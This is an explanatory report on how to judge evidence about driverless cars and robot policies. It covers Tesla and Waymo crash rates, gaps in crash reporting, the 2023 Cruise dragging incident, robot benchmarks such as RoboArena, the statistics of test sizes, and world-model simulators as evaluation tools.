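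The streets may have been easier as well. A Reuters report carried by CTV News (2026) found that Tesla's service in Houston, Miami, Tampa and Orlando covered only quieter districts outside the city centres. According to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, Elluswamy told investors that the record showed cars could drive safely with cameras alone, but the record was far too short to establish that.

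Tesla reported no highway collisions in 26.0 million miles of supervised FSD driving in five European countries, while manually driven Teslas had 88 in 266.8 million miles (EVWire, 2026). At the manual rate, the FSD cars would have had between eight and nine collisions, and the chance of none would be about one in 5,000. This is good evidence that supervised FSD had a lower collision rate than manual driving, although Tesla counted the collisions itself and zecar advises caution until someone else has checked the count.

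Tesla's driverless mileage has grown quickly since July. It passed one million by 3 September, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, and came to nearly two million by the end of that month. Motorhead's crash counts give these approximate rates:

| Period in 2026 | Driverless miles | Reported crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of July | 0.4 million | 9 | 22 |
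| August and September | 1.6 million | 15 | 9 |
| Total | 2 million | 24 | 12 |

Motorhead writes that robotaxi crashes "surged" and grew faster than mileage. But in its own figures for the driverless cars, monthly crashes rose more slowly than mileage, so crashes per mile fell by more than half. There were so few crashes that chance could account for some of that fall.

Tesla's total of 12 crashes per million miles is not comparable with the human rate of 4.06, because companies must report some crashes that a person would never take to the police. Teoh and colleagues judged only 22% of the federal reports they studied to be serious enough to compare with police-reported human crashes. If the same share applied to Tesla, its rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, below the human rate. If all 24 crashes were serious enough, its rate would be about three times the human rate. The comparable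 rate is probably between the two, since NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial bumps in June 2025. To narrow the range, someone would have to judge each crash from its description, as Teoh and colleagues did for Waymo.

As a rough comparison, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million, all under the older rules, which required more reports. Tesla's rate was higher even under the narrower rules, which tentatively suggests that its taxis crash more often than Waymo's did, though the two fleets drove on different streets.

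Some of the crashes provide little evidence about Tesla's policy. Motorhead found five in which a remote employee was driving the taxi, which goes beyond remote assistance. Three of these happened after the company began removing its safety monitors in January. In four of the five, the employee had taken over because the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself.

Later headlines also need careful reading. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the two months after Tesla's purpose-built taxi entered service. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, only four happened during driverless taxi service, all at about 5 miles an hour or less, and the two with injuries happened in tests with a driver. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" robotaxi miles, but Kothari,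 in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that total includes trips with a safety monitor. This matters because in July only 15% of Tesla's 2.5 million paid robotaxi miles were driverless.

### Companies must report crashes but not miles

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes that occur while an automated system is on or within 30 seconds after it turns off. The order does not require them to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA describes it as an early-warning system for defects, and crash reports can be useful for that purpose without mileage. But calculating a crash rate requires mileage, which only Waymo publishes in detail. Tesla has announced occasional totals.

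Outsiders therefore have to estimate the crash rate. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes by Tesla's Austin taxis, which still had monitors on board, over an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January. That is one crash every 57,000 miles, about four times the rate Tesla gives for minor collisions by human drivers. The result could be far off if the mileage estimate was wrong. The comparison also repeats Tesla's mistake in reverse, because it compares every reported robotaxi collision, however minor, with a narrower category of human crashes.

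Companies can also withhold details of the crashes they do report. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that federal records listed one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems as engaged in three more fatal crashes, but that redactions limited what the public could learn about them. Koopman says no other company redacts as much as Tesla, but the practice is common. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the Level 4 crash descriptions they read, and a few had no readable text.

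Missing mileage data matters most when a company has a poor safety record. Teoh and colleagues found 41 possibly police-reportable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, General Motors' taxi company, and 64 by Waymo's. Without Cruise's mileage, they could not compare the two fleets' crash rates.

### What Cruise left out in 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over to clear the lane, which would often be sensible after a side impact. The woman was underneath, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet.

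Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it handled the aftermath. The firm reported in 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Staff played a video at those meetings, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of its first written reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

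Cruise's account was largely true, since a human driver had caused the first collision. But it omitted the part that revealed most about the company's software, which had responded to an extraordinary situation as if it were routine. The case does not prove that other companies conceal such things, but it shows that a reporting rule works badly when the only people who know what happened have a reason to withhold it.

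### Robot demonstrations and outside tests

Robot developers have no comparable duty to report failures, so a buyer or journalist often has only a video. If a robot succeeds in one attempt out of five, a company that films ten attempts has an 89% chance of filming at least one success. An uncut video at normal speed is better evidence than an edited one, but viewers can't tell from it how many other attempts the company filmed.

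Published success rates are more useful, though they often come from few trials. Nine successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 98%. Choosing the best of several versions makes the reported rate even less reliable. Suppose a developer trains eight versions of a policy that all succeed 60% of the time, and tests each ten times. There is a 77% chance that at least one will score 80% or more. The developer can honestly report that score, but the same version would probably do worse in new trials.

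Developers can also tune the test scene by adjusting the camera, lighting or object positions until the policy works. Assran and colleagues, for example, reported that they had tried several camera positions for V-JEPA 2-AC. A tester may also tune the scene unintentionally, by putting a cup where the robot usually grasps it successfully.

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) designed *RoboArena* to prevent most of this. Evaluators at seven universities used the same type of robot arm but chose their own tasks and scenes. Each ran two policies on the same task without knowing which was which, then recorded which had done better. The researchers combined more than 600 of these comparisons into a ranking, using a method related to chess ratings. In its basic form, each policy gets a strength, a or b, and

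P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

A policy whose strength is one point higher than another's should win about 73% of comparisons between them. RoboArena's version also accounts for differences in task difficulty. RoboArena ranked seven policies more accurately than conventional tests at a single site did, which suggests that even a careful laboratory can get misleading results because of the tasks it chooses. But a ranking only compares policies with each other, so the best one could still fail often.

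Other outside tests give a better measure of absolute success. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of a version of Physical Intelligence's π0 in their own laboratory, without training it further. On average, it got about 42% of the way through a task. People moving in the background did not disrupt it, but it sometimes froze partway through. On RoboChallenge, a set of 30 tabletop tasks on physical robots, the newer π0.5 succeeded in about 43% of attempts, even after training on demonstrations of those tasks. It had scored 97.6% on the simulated benchmark LIBERO. That score was a poor guide to how the model would perform on someone else's robot, although the gap does not mean that anyone inflated the score, since the physical tasks were harder.

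### When outsiders are less reliable

Independent evidence suffers from a lack of data, and it is often out of date because developers have replaced the tested system by the time outsiders publish. Teoh and colleagues' data end in 2024, and the π0 that the Pennsylvania researchers tested is now several generations behind the best robot policies. Outsiders can also make serious mistakes, as the retracted comparison of Waymo with New York's taxis showed.

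Many evaluators also have a stake in the results. Insurers fund the institute where Teoh and colleagues work, and RoboArena's contributors include people from Physical Intelligence, whose robot policies it ranks. Blind comparison is a good safeguard against this kind of bias, whoever runs the test.

Critics' examples can be as selective as a company's videos. The senators' letter cites former Tesla employees who labelled recordings for training and described cars hitting a wall or nearly striking children. Their accounts are good evidence that such failures happen, but not of how often they happen. Tesla uses automatic triggers to collect recordings of unusual events, so these employees probably saw far more failures than a typical driver would.

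Company data can be very useful once they are public. Teoh and colleagues needed Waymo's mileage to calculate its crash rate, and their result was less favourable to the company than Waymo's own. Tesla's tables for European regulators contain the best evidence against its tenfold claim. A company has little reason to invent figures that undercut its own advertising, so the tables deserve more trust than the claim.

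### Evidence from weakest to strongest

1. A selected video shows that a system did something at least once.
2. A total of miles or cities shows how widely a system has operated, but not how often it failed or needed help. Wayve's 500 cities and Tesla's 10 million miles are examples.
3. A developer's own failure rate is better, provided that the developer defines a failure and gives the number of attempts or miles. Tesla's figures by road type meet that standard, while "zero notable incidents" does not.
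4. A blind test in which outsiders choose the tasks, as in RoboArena, prevents the developer from tuning the system to the test.
5. An outside analysis of all reported crashes, with the miles driven, measures performance in real use. The study by Teoh and colleagues is the best example for driverless cars, although it had to take Waymo's mileage on trust.
6. In an audited record, outsiders also check the vehicles' logs for missing crashes and miles. An auditor with the Cruise taxi's log could have found the dragging without relying on anyone at the company to mention it.

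## Tests that would settle the question

Waymo prepares each city before its driverless cars carry passengers there, so even an audited record of its crashes would not settle the dispute. The three positions differ over what would happen without that preparation. A test can settle this only if each side agrees beforehand which results would count against its position.

| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
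|---|---|---|
| Broad data and end-to-end training are enough | A policy trained in many other cities needs human intervention in a new one about as rarely as a policy trained there | A large difference that persists as developers add more training cities |
| Learned policies break outside their training data | Failures rise steeply with distance from the training data, and new kinds of failure keep appearing | A nearly flat failure rate far from the training data, or a steady fall in new kinds |
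| Machines need world models or built-in structure | Adding either to a policy reduces failures, most of all in unfamiliar conditions | A policy with neither does equally well there after the same training |

The sides need to agree on numbers for words like "about" and "steeply" before the test begins. For example, a policy might pass if safety drivers intervene less than 1.5 times as often as with the local one, and fail if they intervene more than three times as often. Testing the third position also requires a like-for-like comparison. Waymo's and Tesla's fleets differ in their sensors, maps, training data and streets, so we can't tell from their crash rates which of these matters.

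### A driving test without local preparation

A decisive test of transfer to new places could work like this:

1. The developer freezes its model and gives an auditor a copy.
2. Outsiders draw ten cities at random from a long list, leaving out any where the developer has collected data.
3. The frozen model drives there with no local recordings, no detailed map and no tuning.
4. Independent safety drivers supervise it on routes that the outsiders choose, and the auditor publishes every intervention and the miles driven.
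5. The developer then collects local data and trains a second version. The same drivers supervise both versions on the same routes without knowing which is running.

The second version is needed because some cities are harder than others, as Singapore was in the NAVSIM tests even for a planner trained there. Wayve's drives in more than 500 cities come closest to this test, but they had no ban on local data and no published count of interventions.

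Testers would need far fewer miles if they counted interventions instead of crashes. Suppose the local version needs one intervention every 1,000 miles. To have a good chance of detecting a rate twice as high, testers would need to drive each version about 25,000 miles, enough for about 25 interventions with the local version. Detecting a doubling of Waymo's injury crash rate would take about 37 million miles with each version. Interventions measure danger less directly, since a nervous driver may take over when the car would have handled the situation safely, but testers can replay each intervention in simulation to estimate what would have happened without it.

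For robots, outsiders would choose homes instead of cities. The ban on local data matters just as much there. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a simulated benchmark that does not restrict training data. A large general policy had succeeded in 92 of 96 attempts on it. Policies about 40 times smaller, each trained for a single task on demonstrations recorded close to the test conditions, succeeded in 91, so it was impossible to tell from the scores which policies had generalised.

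Outsiders should also sample new test scenes for each evaluation. On another benchmark, Jiang and colleagues found that one policy completed an average of 4.17 out of five tasks when the blocks started in the published positions, but only 3.14 when they started in new positions within the range it had trained on.

### Changing one condition at a time

A test in a new city measures how much performance drops but does not show why. Canevaro and colleagues could not tell why planners did worse in the new cities they tested, and they hope to separate the possible causes in later work.

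*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that a real robot's performance depended most on the position of the object, slightly less on the camera's viewpoint and least on the height of the table. But the unfamiliar object positions were about 6 inches from familiar ones and the new viewpoint was about 2.5 feet away, while the new table height differed by only 1 inch. To rank these factors fairly, testers would have to vary each over the range found in ordinary homes. A statistical model fitted to the paper's results accurately predicted performance in unfamiliar conditions, which could reduce the number of trials such a test needs.

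Testers could measure how much a driving policy depends on detailed maps and remote human assistance by running the same routes with both aids, with each one alone, and with neither. With assistance off, a safety driver would take over wherever the car would have asked for advice, and each takeover would count as a failure. Suppose the car fails once per 1,000 miles with both aids, twice without the map, three times without assistance and 12 times without either. Removing only one aid at a time would make the policy look fairly independent, because each aid makes up for the loss of the other.

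A company could also measure this during normal service. The car would record its planned action before an assistant replied, and an auditor would count how often the reply changed that plan. The company could also record every path that a validation layer blocks, to measure how much the built-in checks contribute.

### Plotting results against distance from the training data

An "unseen" kitchen may have only a new worktop colour or a completely different layout. A graph of success rate against distance from the nearest training example is therefore more informative than an average over both kinds. The line should stay nearly flat if the policy has learned a general skill and fall if it relies on resemblance to its examples.

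*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) measured this distance with a ball in ten different placements. When the policies had trained on only 12 recordings, success tended to be lower for placements further from the nearest training example (a correlation of −0.53). With 200 recordings, every placement was within 11 millimetres of a training example, and the relationship disappeared. Ten placements are too few to establish the pattern, but the experiment shows how a test can stop measuring generalisation as the training set grows.

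Policies that perform equally well in familiar conditions can perform very differently in unfamiliar ones. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) compared a policy improved by reinforcement learning from a single demonstration with one trained to copy 50 demonstrations. They were about equally successful in familiar conditions, but the reinforcement-learning policy, which had trained in a much narrower range of situations, did worse when the researchers moved the starting positions.

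The distance between a test and the training data can be measured in millimetres for a ball on a table, but streets and kitchens have no comparable measure. In *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026) propose a method called RADAR. It uses a robot policy's network to turn the opening image and instruction of each task into a list of numbers, and finds the training examples whose lists are most similar to the test's. A vision-language model then compares these examples with the test and classifies the test as in-distribution, different only in appearance or requiring different movements.

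With the best model, RADAR classified 92.5% of picking and placing tests correctly, but only 73% of tests for unzipping a lunch bag and 55% for folding a dress, where the differences were harder to see. RADAR also uses only the opening image, so it can miss a difference that emerges later, such as a tight fit when the robot inserts a part. Its three categories are too coarse for a graph, but the distances calculated in its first step could be plotted.

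The larger obstacle is that outsiders seldom know what a commercial model was trained on. They could send their test scenes to the developer, which would search its own recordings and publish the distances while an auditor checked a sample. This seems practical, since the RADAR researchers, several of them at Google DeepMind, searched a private collection of more than a million demonstrations. The network that measures similarity doesn't have to be the one being tested, so an auditor could use the same network for every company.

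### How many attempts a test needs

For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of attempts in each condition is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling a 90% success rate from a 70% one takes about 60 attempts per condition. Telling 70% from 60% takes about 356, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field. These numbers of attempts give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests on real robots usually use only 10 to 60 trials. With ten attempts, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way, as *RoboLab* (2026) notes.

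Testers need fewer attempts if they start both policies from identical scenes. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference in success rates if the policies have different outcomes in 30% of scenes. Unmatched tests would need over 90 attempts per policy when success rates are near 50%.

Snyder and colleagues also let testers stop early. Their method starts with an evidence score of 1 and, after each pair of attempts, multiplies it by

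1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

Here r₁ and r₀ are the results of the new and old policies, each between 0 and 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen from earlier results. With ξ fixed at 0.5, a win for the new policy multiplies the score by 1.5 and a loss halves it. Testers stop when the score reaches 20, which happens at most 5% of the time if the new policy is no better. With ξ at 0.5, eight straight wins would reach that score. Giving partial credit for unfinished tasks shortens testing, and the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than a test of fixed size.

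More attempts in the same few homes or with the same few objects do not make up for a lack of variety. Abuelsamen estimates that measuring a success rate on unfamiliar objects to within 10 percentage points takes about 93 different objects. Of the 40 papers in Abuelsamen's survey that reported how many unfamiliar objects they used, half used ten or fewer.

### Estimating the kinds of failure nobody has seen

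Testers can plan trials only for conditions they can name. For the long tail, they can instead estimate how likely the next failure is to be of a kind that nobody has recorded. The Good–Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives a simple estimate:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ f₁/n

Here n is the number of failures so far and f₁ is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once. The rule makes sense if we imagine removing one failure from the record and treating it as the next to occur. It would look new only if the record held no others of its kind, which is true of f₁ of the n failures.

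Suppose a fleet has had 200 failures, 30 of which were of kinds seen only once. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 30/200, or 15%. If another 15 kinds appeared twice, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points.

This percentage can mislead when engineers fix failures as they go. Suppose the 200 failures happened over 10 million miles, with new kinds appearing about three times per million miles. The company then fixes most of the kinds it has seen, and the next 10 million miles bring only 40 failures, 30 of them of new kinds. The share of new kinds has risen from 15% to 75%, although the cars fail far less often. The number of new kinds per million miles is therefore a better measure to plot, because it has stayed at about three.

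If that curve fell over time, it would support the developers' view that a large fleet can work through the long tail. If it stayed flat, the critics would be right that new rare kinds keep appearing about as fast as before, though a flat curve at a very low level might still be acceptable. The record has to be very long. If the three new kinds per million miles came from 100,000 equally rare kinds, the curve would take about 3.5 billion miles to fall by a tenth. The record also has to cover the same kinds of road throughout, because a company could otherwise lower the curve by keeping its cars off freeways.

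The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applied a version of the rule to wearable-sensor recordings of people's movements. The recordings contained 14 kinds when sorted by activity alone. Sorting them by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement as well produced 78 kinds, and more of them were rare. A driving company could likewise lower its estimate by treating closed ramps, coned-off lanes and police traffic breaks as one kind, so outsiders should define the kinds before they see the failures.

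### When the software changes

A failure rate describes one version of the software. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that updates undermine the usual assumption that the rate is constant. Strictly, each update restarts the count of miles and failures. At four million miles a week, a version of Waymo's software that stayed in use for six weeks would cover 24 million miles. At the company's usual rates, it would have about 16 injury crashes but probably no serious ones.

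Earlier evidence can still be useful. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows how to use it, with cautious assumptions, to set a prior confidence in the system's safety, and then update that confidence with road miles. Waymo's August 2025 release introduced the school-bus fault into cars with a long safety record, which is a reason to give limited weight to miles driven before a release.

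A better approach would be to install each update on a random half of the fleet and leave the old version on the rest for a few weeks. Both halves would operate in the same weather and traffic, so a difference in their failure rates would probably be due to the update.

### Testing inside simulators and world models

Real trials are slow, but simulated trials can give badly wrong estimates of real performance. Abuelsamen cites a robot policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts in simulation and in 47 of 50 on the real arm.

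In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) tested whether a learned world model could do better. They trained one on 381 hours of a robot clearing a table, putting utensils into one bin and rubbish into another. They tested seven versions of π0.5, four on this task and three with the destinations swapped, a task absent from the world model's training. Each version made 36 or 37 real runs and as many simulated runs from the same starting scenes. Judges who did not know which runs were real scored whether the robot followed the instruction, lifted the objects and placed them correctly.

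Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.984 on the familiar task but 0.870 on the swapped task, no better than an existing world model's. The 0.870 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from three policies with three scores each, and following the instruction was much easier than placing the objects. Given the real success rates in the paper, a simulator that gave every policy the same three scores could have reached about 0.74.

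To catch some of its own errors, the system infers the robot's movements from the images it has generated and stops the run if these movements differ too much from the ones the policy commanded. Without this check, the overall correlation fell from 0.929 to 0.871.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives better evidence about unfamiliar conditions. The researchers edited images to add coloured cloths, soft toys or new objects, used a video model to simulate policies acting from those images, then recreated the scenes with real robots. The simulator correctly predicted that new objects would hurt performance most and soft toys least. But it predicted success rates that were too low, objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the videos, and the runs lasted only eight seconds.

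Such simulators can already help developers choose between policies and decide what to test on real robots. They cannot yet replace a real test in an unfamiliar place, because the world model is also likely to be less accurate there. *XEWorld* (2026) found that every world model it tested did worse with robots that were not in the model's training data. Errors tended to be larger for robots that looked less familiar, but with only five robots, the strength of that relationship is very uncertain.

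Developers can correct simulated results with a sample of matched real trials. According to Abuelsamen, one such method reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when simulated and real results agree closely, but not at all when they don't. Automatic scoring would save more labour, but *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that even good scoring models had trouble recognising when a robot had recovered from a mistake.

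### What regulators test now

The European Union approves driverless systems using scenario tests, road tests and monitoring after sale. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that this process never resolves the uncertainty before cars reach the public, and makes the public part of a continuing experiment. In June a United Nations body adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). They will require manufacturers to have audited safety processes, credible tests and monitoring in service (Xinhua, *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026). In November the International Organization for Standardization published a standard for showing that virtual test results are trustworthy (Highways News, *First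 international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*).

No regulator appears to require a frozen driving system to be tested, without local data, in a city chosen by outsiders. Regulators have little reason to require this, because they need to know whether a car is safe where it will operate, and local preparation helps make it safe. For robots, RoboArena lets outsiders choose the tasks and scenes, but it does not control what data the policies were trained on. Researchers will probably have to run a full test of transfer to new places, working with a company willing to let them publish the result.
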